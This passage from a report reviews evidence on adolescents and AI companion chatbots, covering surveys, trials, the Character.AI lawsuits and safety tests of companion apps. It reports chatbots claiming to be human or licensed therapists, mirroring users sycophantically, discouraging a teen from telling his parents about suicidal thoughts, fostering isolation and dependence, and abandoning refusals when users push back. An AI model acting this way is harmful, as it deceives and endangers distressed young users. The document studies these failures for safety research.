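*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reports one of the few experiments with minors. In it, 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 saw two short chatbot conversations about a student whose group had ignored her ideas. The chatbot said in one version that it cared and would always be there, while in the other it gave similar advice more impersonally and mentioned that AI does not have feelings. Among adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% chose the warmer version and 14% the more impersonal one. Parents choosing for their children were twice as likely as the adolescents to prefer the impersonal version.

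The adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had weaker family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety. Their anxiety was about 0.6 standard deviations higher than that of adolescents who preferred the plain chatbot, though only about 35 did. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. The young people whom a companion might affect most may therefore also be the most drawn to it, but the participants only read conversations, and the study did not measure the effects of chatting.

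The result also bears on the proposal to make impersonal chatbots the default for minors. The adolescents rated the impersonal and warmer chatbots as similarly helpful, but felt less close to the impersonal one and trusted it less. That is roughly what the proposal's supporters want, though some teenagers may switch to a warmer chatbot.

Teenagers describe more benefits from AI companions than parents do. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code 1,628 Reddit posts about young people and AI companions, after checking the model's coding against that of humans. Emotional support appeared as a benefit in 27% of posts from teenagers' forums and 5% of posts from parents' forums. Sexual content appeared as a risk in 6% of posts from teenagers' forums and 47% of posts from parents' forums. But the two groups raised attachment and dependence almost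 equally often, at 19% and 16%, so teenagers aren't simply less worried than adults.

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice. A parent can see that a daughter who chats until two in the morning is tired at breakfast, or spot a sexual message in a chat log, but sees nothing unusual when she vents about a quarrel with a friend and feels better. This is plausible, but parents also tend to post when something has gone wrong. Only 139 of the posts came from parents' forums, so the 5% represents about seven posts. Nobody verified that the writers in the teenage forums were teenagers.

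Namvarpour and colleagues found a similar mix in their larger collection of posts about attachment and overreliance. Writers described finding comfort and trying out relationships, but also replacing friends and falling behind at school. These accounts describe what the experience is like, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Chatbots designed as treatment

Some of the most encouraging results come from a different kind of product than companion and role-play chatbots. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants, mostly adolescents and young adults aged 15 to 39. The chatbots reduced distress by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, which would leave the typical user better off than about 64% of the comparison group. Depressive symptoms fell by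 0.43 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.37.

These chatbots were designed to relieve distress or encourage healthy behaviour, and many taught techniques from established therapies. A companion chatbot has no treatment programme. It may comfort a boy who avoids school because he is anxious, whereas a treatment would usually help him go back in small steps. A treatment also has a goal, and the user can stop after reaching it.

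The most consistent results came from systems that choose their replies from a prepared set, so someone can check every sentence in advance. For systems that generate new text, as companions do, Feng and colleagues found the overall evidence inconclusive. Some trials also compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list, which can make almost any attention look beneficial.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and graded the evidence on therapeutic chatbots and companions separately. They found the strongest support for therapeutic chatbots relieving symptoms in the short term in some settings, while the evidence that companions reduce loneliness over time was still emerging. A company that defends a companion chatbot by citing trials of therapeutic ones is relying on evidence about a different kind of product.

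### How a companion might help or harm

The simplest proposed mechanism is displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with friends. The most direct support comes from the trial in which people gave up AI and their social contact rose. Zhang and colleagues found that more involved Character.AI users spent less time with people in person, but they measured that time only at the second survey, so the users may have been seeing fewer people first and turned to characters as a result.

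Asking people directly whether AI has displaced their time with others can exaggerate the effect. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 companion users aged 18 to 29, so the sample included no minors. Heavier users were lonelier, with a correlation of 0.35, and their belief that AI had reduced their time with others statistically accounted for about a third of that link. Companion use had a correlation of 0.44 with this belief, but only −0.11 with how often respondents reported seeing friends or family. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that mediation analysis, the method used to estimate the belief's share of the link, cannot show which factor came first when all the answers come from one survey.

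Chatbot use would also have to take up a lot of time to displace time with other people, and few of the children in Maheux and colleagues' device logs spent that much time on AI apps. Even the heaviest user might otherwise have spent the evening alone.

Companions may also help by letting people rehearse social situations. A shy 15-year-old could practise asking someone to a dance, and some young people say they use characters this way. But no trial described here shows that this practice helps them with real people. Replika did not improve social health in three weeks. One reason may be that a character that is always patient gives its user little practice in being patient, or in dealing with someone who is bored or disagrees. In the student trial, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were less likely to respond to it with empathy.

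Reassurance seeking could do harm even if it takes little time. An anxious person asks whether everything will be all right, feels better for a while, and then needs to ask again. Friends get tired of this and may eventually say so, but a chatbot will answer the twentieth time as kindly as the first. The 15-year-old who kept asking ChatGPT about his chemistry grade may have been doing this, or may just have been nervous before a test.

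The evidence here is thin. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt more supported by chatbots later reported more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. But in one interval, feeling supported also directly predicted less loneliness. The study could not separate changes within a student from lasting differences between students, because the statistical model meant to do so produced no solution. It also did not measure reassurance seeking.

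Attachment has the best experimental support, because Kirk and colleagues increased it by changing the AI. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful. Emotional dependence means distress when the chatbot is absent, or a reliance that crowds out other relationships. Kirk and colleagues' trial found some sadness at parting, but no measurable decline in social health. After a week of use, Fang and colleagues' participants averaged only 1.45 on a five-point dependence scale. These participants were adults who had a daily task to complete and had not sought a companion out of need.

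### A study that would answer the question for adolescents

A useful trial would recruit teenagers aged 13 to 17 who already use companion chatbots, with their own consent and their parents'. Asking a 14-year-old who has never used one to start for research would be hard to justify. Researchers could randomly assign participants to carry on as before, use a version with less relationship-seeking behaviour, or stop for several months. Those who stop should be given a specific activity, because the effect of quitting depends on what fills the time. Some could exchange daily messages with another student, while others should get an ordinary game, so that the trial can separate the effect of losing the companion from the benefits of a new friend.

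The researchers would need device logs as well as questionnaires, because a girl who has to give up Character.AI may open PolyBuzz in a browser instead. They should still count her in the group assigned to stop. Otherwise that group would lose the teenagers who found it hardest to quit, and quitting would look easier than it is. The main outcomes should include time with friends, sleep, anxiety and loneliness, measured over a school year because friendships can take months to fade.

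A simple comparison also needs about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If only the loneliest quarter of teenagers is affected, a trial of that size would be too small to measure the effect clearly unless the researchers recruited extra lonely teenagers from the start. Researchers should also say in advance which groups they expect to benefit or suffer, because anyone who compares enough groups afterwards will find an apparent effect in one of them by chance.

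A trial of existing users can't show what happens when a child first starts using a companion chatbot. To study that, researchers could follow several thousand children from about age 11, before most of them use one, and survey them every few weeks. They could then check whether a child's sleep or friendships began to change before or after the first long chats. Maheux has called for research of this kind, combining records of behaviour with young people's own reports, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026).

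Character.AI's under-18 ban also created a natural experiment. Researchers could compare users just under 18 in November 2025 with those just over. The two groups differed little except that the younger one lost open-ended chat. The comparison would need well-being data from before and after the ban, and many minors had probably given a false age. The Ontario survey spanned the ban, running from May 2025 to March 2026, but its questions were about AI chatbots in general, so it can't isolate the effect of losing one app.

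Even a large trial would miss the rarest harms. If a companion contributed to a catastrophe for one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,600 users would most likely contain no such case.

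## Deaths, lawsuits and the question of cause

Harms too rare for a research trial to detect usually become known through individual cases. Since October 2024, parents in several American states have sued Character.AI over two deaths by suicide, a suicide attempt, and alleged sexual and psychological abuse of their children. The company settled the best-known cases in January 2026, before any jury heard them. The public record therefore consists mostly of allegations, in the form of complaints and the chat excerpts that lawyers put in them, along with one long ruling on whether the first case could go ahead.

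### The family lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The fullest account of her claims is the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). In it, Judge Anne Conway treated Garcia's allegations as true, as judges must when deciding whether a case can proceed. Garcia alleges that Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023 and grew attached to characters based on Game of Thrones, and that some conversations became romantic and sexual. By her account, he quit a basketball team, spent more time alone, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media.

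His parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with the character moments before he died. Court documents show that the character encouraged him to "come home", according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

Juliana Peralta of Colorado died at 13, three months before Sewell. She was an honor-roll student who felt isolated and began confiding in a character called Hero, according to her parents' lawsuit, which The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) describes. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represents the families, alleges that characters drew her into sexually explicit conversations and isolated her from family and friends. It also alleges that she told the characters several times she planned to take her life, and that the company neither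 intervened nor offered help.

In a CBS News interview with Juliana's family, this was compared to telling a wall. The comparison describes a failure to help, while the lawsuit also accuses the company of doing harm. American law treats the two differently, because people usually have no duty to rescue a stranger but do have a duty not to endanger one.

Three other suits involve children who survived. The law center alleges that "Nina", a 15-year-old New Yorker, attempted suicide after her mother blocked the app, and wrote that the chatbots had made her feel loved. She has since stopped using the app and recovered. The parents of "T.S.", a 13-year-old in Colorado, had blocked internet access and vetted every app she requested, but found in August 2025 that she had been using Character.AI. Two Texas families allege that characters sexually abused their children and encouraged self-harm and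 violence against parents who limited screen time.

Nina's case shows how hard it is to describe a cause even when the order of events is clear. She made the attempt after losing the app, not after a conversation on it. Two arguments about the cause could both be true. Her family can argue that the product created the dependence that made losing it dangerous, and the company could answer that a girl in that much distress needed help before anyone took away something she relied on.

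### What the families had to prove

Garcia brought several claims, each of which required her to prove something different.

| Claim | What the family has to show | Conway's ruling in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | A defect caused the harm, even if the maker took reasonable care | Could proceed for defects in the app, but not for ideas expressed in it |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm | Could proceed, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
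| Failure to warn | A proper warning would have prevented the harm | Could proceed, because Garcia says she would have kept Sewell off the app |
| Deceptive trade practices | Deception harmed the user | Could proceed, because characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct aimed at the person suing, or in front of her | Dismissed |

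Conway also let claims against Google continue. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power to Character.AI, and that Google's researchers had already warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words.

The first claim depended on whether Character.AI is a product. The company called it a service, and courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a lawsuit alleging that the app distracted a driver who then hit someone. Conway similarly distinguished Character.AI's design from the words and ideas in it. She allowed Garcia to sue over the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the decision to give characters human mannerisms.

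That line is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot's reply. Suppose a company trains a model to favor messages that keep users talking, and Captain Wren then begs Ada not to leave. The message consists of words, but it also results from a design decision. A family could probably challenge the training under Conway's approach, but would still have to show that the training produced the message.

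Some lawyers object to holding AI companies liable without fault. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that courts see the injury but not the benefits that companies will withhold if they fear such liability. The worry is reasonable for a system that helps many people in ways nobody notices. But it applies less to negligence claims, which require only reasonable care, and the lasting benefits of companions are uncertain.

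### The free-speech defence

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the whole case. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. The company reasoned that if parents could not sue over a song or a game, they could not sue over a conversation with a character.

Conway accepted part of this. She held that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but it still had to show that the output was speech, and at this early stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. In her view, the characters' resemblance to those in video games mattered only if they shared the features that earn games protection. She also drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a Supreme Court case about social media, which was whether any person has made an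 expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision to a language model.

The ruling postponed deciding whether chatbot output is protected speech, but free-speech advocates still disliked it. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises it. They have a point about role-play. Someone wrote Wren's description and Ada writes half of the story, so the conversation contains plenty of human expression even if nobody chose Wren's latest line. But winning this argument might not have saved the company from every claim, because the lack of an age check is not a form of expression.

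### What the settlements leave undecided

On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms. LexisNexis' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* described a "settlement in principle" that still needed final documents and court approval. Mealey's *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots’ Harm To Minors* (2025) counted six known suits by September 2025, so at least one may have remained unsettled.

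A settlement is poor evidence about cause. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would cost more, or because it does not want a jury to read its internal messages. A family may settle to avoid being cross-examined about their child. The agreements did not resolve whether the app was defective, whether its output is protected speech, or whether it contributed to either death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges may follow or ignore it.

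They also keep evidence out of public view, as private arbitration can. Another mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI had pushed her family into arbitration and then refused to take part. She also said the company had made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his care team's advice. This is one side's account, but it helps explain why outsiders know so little about some of these cases.

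### The states' cases

A state can sue without representing a particular child, and it can ask a court to change how a company operates. Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on January 8, 2026, the day after the settlement filing. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first case of its kind by a state. The attorney general, Russell Coleman, wants civil penalties and an order to stop the company from deploying what he calls dangerous technology, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. WKMS (2026) reported his claim that thousands of Kentuckians under 18 were active users, along with the company's promise to defend its technology and its commitment to safety.

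An unredacted version of the complaint became public in October 2026. It alleges that characters sometimes advised users to harm or kill themselves, as Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters. The conversations date from 2025, and some allegedly involved children. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not. This is weak evidence about what happened in 2025, because the company had since added safeguards and may have changed its models. The complaint is stronger evidence that such replies occurred than of how often they occurred or what users did next.

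Pennsylvania has taken action over a character that posed as a doctor. A case about a false credential does not have to rest on proof that anyone died or became ill, so cause is a much smaller problem. Garcia's suit raised a similar issue, because Sewell had talked to a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. But Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed this claim.

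Other states had been investigating since Garcia sued. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says the investigation had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The attorneys general also worry that a buyer could reverse the restrictions on minors, which the company adopted voluntarily.

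Companies that make general assistants face similar accusations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety, used sycophancy to build dependence and collected children's data without proper consent. If those allegations are right, a chatbot can cause this kind of harm without playing a fictional character.

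### Thirty-six cases in the news

Reporters have described many more cases than courts have. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone's mental health deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the articles. Character.AI featured in ten, all about minors. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults.

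These figures count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. They also don't show that chatbots are deadlier for minors. The researchers searched for words such as "suicide" and "psychosis", so they could not have found teenagers who felt better after talking to a character. Lawsuits shape the sample too. Of the 45 articles with recorded information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and the earliest article dates from September 16, 2025, the day the law center announced its suits over Juliana, Nina and T.S. Lawyers bring cases about the gravest injuries, and those cases give reporters both a story and chat logs.

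Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, and only one relied mainly on a police or medical record. Only 18 gave readers a crisis resource, such as 988, which people in the United States can call or text when they are thinking about suicide.

The medical literature has some of the same problems. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) analyses 35 "cases", but several are reviews or opinion articles, and one is Chung and colleagues' collection of news stories, so the same death could easily appear more than once. A more useful entry is a series of 38 patients from a large psychiatric service, whose records linked chatbot use to worsening delusions, self-harm, eating disorders and other symptoms. These reports come from clinicians rather than litigation, but the patients' median age was 28,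 all were already in psychiatric care, and nobody had systematically measured how much they used chatbots.

### How many deaths to expect by chance

In 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded about 9 suicides per 100,000 people aged 14 to 18. The News International attributed roughly two million American accounts on Character.AI to minors. Among two million adolescents, the CDC rate would mean about 180 suicides a year even if the app had no effect on anyone. The expected number among actual users could be lower, because suicide is rarer among younger children, or higher, because unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out the app's characters.

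Coincidences of timing would also be common. If a quarter of those two million opened the app on a typical day, about 45 of the 180 would have used it on the day they died, and their families might find a conversation from the last hours of their child's life.

Here are three invented possibilities for the same two million users.

| Effect of the app in one year | Total deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 180 |
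| Raises the number of deaths by a fifth | 216 |
| Prevents 40 deaths and causes 20 | 160 |

A few publicly known deaths over several years are consistent with any of these rows, because nobody has counted all the deaths among users. A full count would help, but it would not be enough to show whether the app caused deaths. Chance alone could move a total of 180 up or down by about 26, so 216 would be unusually high. But the total might be that high only because the app attracted teenagers who were already at higher risk.

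In the last row, the app lowers the total number of deaths but still causes 20 of them, so a lower total would not show that the app caused no deaths. In the middle row, only 36 of the 216 deaths, or one in six, would be due to the app. A civil court generally asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so if it had only this statistic, it would have to reject every family's claim, including the 36 that were right. The court would need evidence about each case to identify those 36.

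### What a transcript can show

A transcript can provide some of that evidence. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old who died in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. If a log shows that a boy was ready to tell his mother, that the chatbot talked him out of it and that he then kept quiet, the product made his situation worse by taking away a chance of help, whatever its average effect on two million other people. The log still can't prove that he would have lived if he had told her.

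Sewell's conversations are harder to interpret. In one exchange that Garcia quotes, he wrote that he would keep living to get back to the character. A defence lawyer might argue that this shows the attachment protected him for a time. Garcia could answer that an app should never have become a 14-year-old's reason to live. The words "come home" are ordinary in a love story, and a model continuing one could produce them without representing what he meant. That may explain the reply, but it doesn't excuse the company if the company could have foreseen that a child would talk about suicide during role-play.

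Lawyers also choose which parts of a log to quote, and no log records what happened at school or at home. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point, and that some users drift towards a crisis over days or weeks. The last messages get the most attention, but a change in the previous month, such as a girl no longer mentioning her friends, might show more about what the product was doing.

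### Evidence that would help

Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk or whether they seek help. Psychiatric records show how ill someone became but seldom what a chatbot wrote. A chat-log study that Abesadze and colleagues summarise covers 391,562 messages from adults whose conversations had spiralled into delusion, but it has no comparable users who stayed well.

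An independent body could link chat logs to hospital and death records, with names removed, for every user in a given period, and compare those who told a character they were thinking about suicide. Because a model's replies are partly random, two teenagers in nearly identical conversations will sometimes get different answers. Suppose that among 10,000 such teenagers, half got a reply that continued the story and half got one that urged them to contact someone. If 150 of the first group and 100 of the second were injured by self-harm in the following week, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers would have to count injuries separately from hospital visits to ask for help, since a good reply should increase those visits.

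Coroners could check for chatbot use after every adolescent suicide, not only when a parent suspects it, and researchers could compare the results with use among similar living teenagers. Without that comparison, finding that a teenager who died had used a chatbot is weak evidence that it contributed to the death.

Character.AI's old chats with minors would be the most relevant records, but they may not survive the bankruptcy, since the sale leaves out accounts that the company knows belong to minors. Deleting those chats would protect the children who wrote them from future buyers, but would destroy the best evidence of how the product affected them. A court could instead order the company to transfer the records to a custodian who may use them only for approved health research.

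## Safeguards inside the chat, and how they perform in tests

Juliana Peralta's parents allege that Character.AI did nothing when she told its characters that she planned to take her life. Companies can add software that intervenes in such cases, and the case for letting minors use open-ended chat depends on how well the software works. In tests, companion apps have responded to distressed users far worse than most general assistants, so they could improve a lot. But general assistants also often miss a risk that a teenager only hints at, and such hints are common in role-play.

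### Common safeguards and their weak points

A company can build a separate model for teenagers, trained to avoid romance and to react sooner to signs of distress, or it can run its usual model under stricter instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, announced on August 18, 2026, is closer to the second approach. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to 13- to 17-year-olds. On a role-play platform, a teenage model would still have to work from whatever description a character's maker wrote, so its training must be strong enough to override a description of, for example, a possessive vampire.

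Filters are usually smaller models that score each message or reply and block those above a threshold. Because danger is rare, even a good filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from a user in real danger, and a filter catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so about eleven in twelve alarms would be false. The share would probably be higher on a role-play platform, because its users write fiction about murder and heartbreak. If the company raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the filter misses more of the real cases.

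Filters often miss sexual content too, though it should be easier to detect. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) tested characters that were not supposed to produce adult content by asking them questions about it. On average, the characters gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions.

A platform can also hide some characters from teenagers. This could help, since Wei and colleagues found that some characters on each platform were less safe than others, and they trained a program to identify the less safe ones fairly accurately. But on half of the 16 platforms they tested, the most popular characters were significantly less safe than a random selection, so a company would have to hide some of its users' favorites. Hiding characters also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so a character like Captain Wren, whose description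 would pass any review, could still turn romantic.

Crisis pop-ups show a helpline number when a filter detects talk of suicide or self-harm, so they don't appear if the filter misses it. Even when one appears, the character may carry on with the story as soon as the user closes it. The language model's input doesn't include the pop-up unless the company adds it.

Characters can also contradict reminders that they are not human. In Common Sense Media's tests for *Social AI Companions*, companions often claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat or sleep. *When Compliance Is Not Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues, 2026) adds that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not reliably remove its emotional influence on someone in distress.

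Time limits are better suited to preventing lost sleep than dangerous replies. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) got some chatbots to endorse harmful plans within 15 to 30 minutes of chat, so a limit of an hour a day would not have prevented those replies. A strict limit could also cut a teenager off in the middle of a crisis.

Reports to parents range from weekly totals of time spent to alerts about dangerous conversations. ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to send such alerts, but Common Sense Media received none when its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations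 produced alerts. Unreliable alerts are in one respect worse than none, because a parent who hears nothing may reasonably assume that nothing is wrong. Reliable alerts also have a drawback, because some teenagers will stop confiding in anything that reports to their parents.

### Why long role-play is hard to police

Suppose Ada tells Captain Wren on Monday, outside the story, that she has failed an exam and her parents are furious. On Thursday, her character tells him that she would like to go wherever the fog goes and not come back. That line fits a ghost story, so a filter that scores one message at a time is unlikely to flag it, though a person who had read Monday's message might worry. By Thursday, Monday's message may have dropped out of the context window. The software's saved notes may also omit the exam, even if they include smaller details such as Ada's dislike of gulls.

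Chatbots miss this kind of hint even when it isn't hidden in a story. One of Clark's fictional teenagers, a depressed girl, said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", and three of the ten chatbots supported her. All ten had responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 general-purpose models, some of which write out their reasoning before they reply. When a teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the reasoning treated it as a safety concern 69% of the time. In most of the other cases, the reasoning mentioned the sign but didn't connect it to any danger.

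Companion apps also tend to agree with their users, which becomes more dangerous as a conversation turns to darker subjects. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) classed 91% of Replika's replies as supporting or mirroring what the user had said. When a simulated user said they intended to do something risky, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. Each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one harmful reply makes another more likely.

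Users can also get past a refusal by pushing back. Mock and colleagues copied conversations at the point where a chatbot had set a limit, then continued one copy with a teenager who accepted the limit and another with a teenager who pushed back. Pushing back raised failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication advice and help with substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points. When the teenager turned down help from other people, the rate of failure to discourage emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. Several of the chatbots Clark tested likewise expressed concern at first, then approval when pressed.

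A company could avoid much of this by banning dark themes, but that would also ruin a lot of harmless fiction. Wei and colleagues point out that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth, and some of the young users in Blake and colleagues' study wrote sad and angry plots on purpose. Role-play also works against a model's training more directly, because people who want to get round an assistant's restrictions often ask it to play a part, and on a role-play platform the model is always playing one.

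### What the tests found

Two studies compare companion apps with general assistants in emergencies. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) examines how 25 chatbots respond to adolescents facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), led by a Singapore government agency, separates users who are thinking about suicide from those who are planning it. The table lists both studies with three other tests. The percentages in different rows measure different things.

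| Test | Date | Companion and role-play products | General assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Published August 2025 | Nomi endorsed 5 of 6 harmful ideas, Replika 3, two Character.AI characters 3 and 1 | ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed 1 of 6 each |
| Brewster and colleagues | March–July 2025 | 22% of responses appropriate | 83% appropriate |
| Wei and colleagues | Published February 2026 | 65.1% of answers unsafe | 17.7% unsafe |
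| Juneja and Lomidze | Published July 2026 | Harmful replies: Replika 15.2%, Character.AI 35.7% | Not tested |
| Liao and colleagues | May–July 2026 | Repeated harmful behaviour in 77–93% of conversations | 10–83% |

Clark, a psychiatrist, posed as three troubled teenagers and, as each one, asked ten chatbots to approve two bad ideas. Clark reports 19 endorsements out of 60, or 32%, though the figures for individual chatbots add up to 20. All ten opposed trying cocaine, but nine approved of a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without speaking to any human. Six failed to suggest that a 14-year-old boy tell an adult about a teacher who had asked him out. The chatbots were best at refusing obviously forbidden things and worst at refusing a plan that sounded like self-care. Clark tested each idea only once on each chatbot, so a repeat test could easily rank the products differently.

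Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (April 2025) describes tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions, run with Stanford's Brainstorm lab. Testers could easily obtain sexual content on Character.AI even with its safeguards for teenagers switched on. When a tester said her friends were worried about her use of a companion, companions discouraged her from listening to her friends. The published summary gives examples but no failure rates, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards failed.

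Brewster and colleagues provide more useful evidence on frequency. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. Companions referred the user to a specific source of help in 11% of conversations, compared with 73% for general assistants. The paediatricians gave the top rating for empathy to 42% of companion responses and 93% of assistant responses, even though companions are sold for emotional support. However, half of the companions had fewer than 1.8 million visits a month, so the average may not describe the most popular apps.

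The 65.1% figure from Wei and colleagues' test should be read with more caution. They asked 5,000 questions, each in a new chat, on subjects ranging from toxic language to defamation and computer security. They chose versions that earlier researchers had deliberately made difficult, and few resemble anything a distressed teenager would say. The result is stronger evidence that role-play platforms have weak general protections than that they handle crises badly. Talkie, PolyBuzz and Character.AI, the platforms teenagers have used most, were among the five with the fewest unsafe answers.

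Juneja and Lomidze tested longer conversations. They used a language model to play nine people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or violent resentment of women. None was presented as a minor. After some small talk, each simulated user raised a series of risky subjects, with up to 15 turns on each. Replika gave harmful replies most often to the users with eating disorders, at 26.6% of replies. In one case, it promised to support a plan to go without food the next day. None of its replies to explicit suicidal thoughts were harmful, but 47% were harmful when a depressed user was withdrawing from other people. "You don't need anyone else," it wrote. "I'm here for you." Clark found the same weakness.

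The exact rates are uncertain because a language model decided which replies were harmful, and it disagreed with human judgement on about 13% of the replies the researchers checked. That is nearly as high as the rate of harmful replies it reported for Replika. The large differences between subjects are more reliable than the overall rates.

Liao and colleagues ran 960 conversations of 20 turns with the public versions of six products. Their simulated users included a teenage boy and girl, two young adults, a middle-aged man and an elderly person, all based in Singapore. Another language model marked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as minimising distress, replacing professional care or encouraging a dangerous plan. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five such marks.

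| Product | Conversations with five or more marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

One reply could receive several marks, so five marks could mean fewer than five bad replies. The character's role made little difference. A best friend character got almost the same result as a bully, so limiting which characters teenagers can find would have achieved little here. Grok's score also shows that a general assistant is not automatically safer.

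Replika and two of the three Character.AI characters did worse when the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. Replika's average rose from 6 marks per conversation to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. With teenage users who were thinking about suicide, companions averaged 10.6 marks and assistants 4.2. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for minors, so the simulated teenagers were using the adult version, as a real teenager would after giving a false age.

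Replika's results in the two studies are hard to reconcile. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies about active suicidal thoughts, but they tested only around 30 replies on that subject and rated each only as harmful or not. Liao and colleagues counted more kinds of failure, including replies that merely downplayed the problem. The app may also have changed between the tests. Together, the studies suggest that Replika often avoids openly endorsing suicide but handles long conversations about it badly.

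### How much better instructions can do

Mock and colleagues give the best evidence on whether a company can fix these problems, though they tested no companion apps. Twelve clinicians helped write 106 situations involving 13- to 17-year-olds. These became 983 versions, in which the teenager disclosed more or less, accepted or declined help, or challenged a refusal. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations. In half of them, they added an instruction in which they told the model that the user was a teenager and asked it to avoid romance and emotional dependence, encourage support from trusted people, and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help.

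The instruction reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. It worked much better on some problems than on others.

| Failure | Without the instruction | With it |
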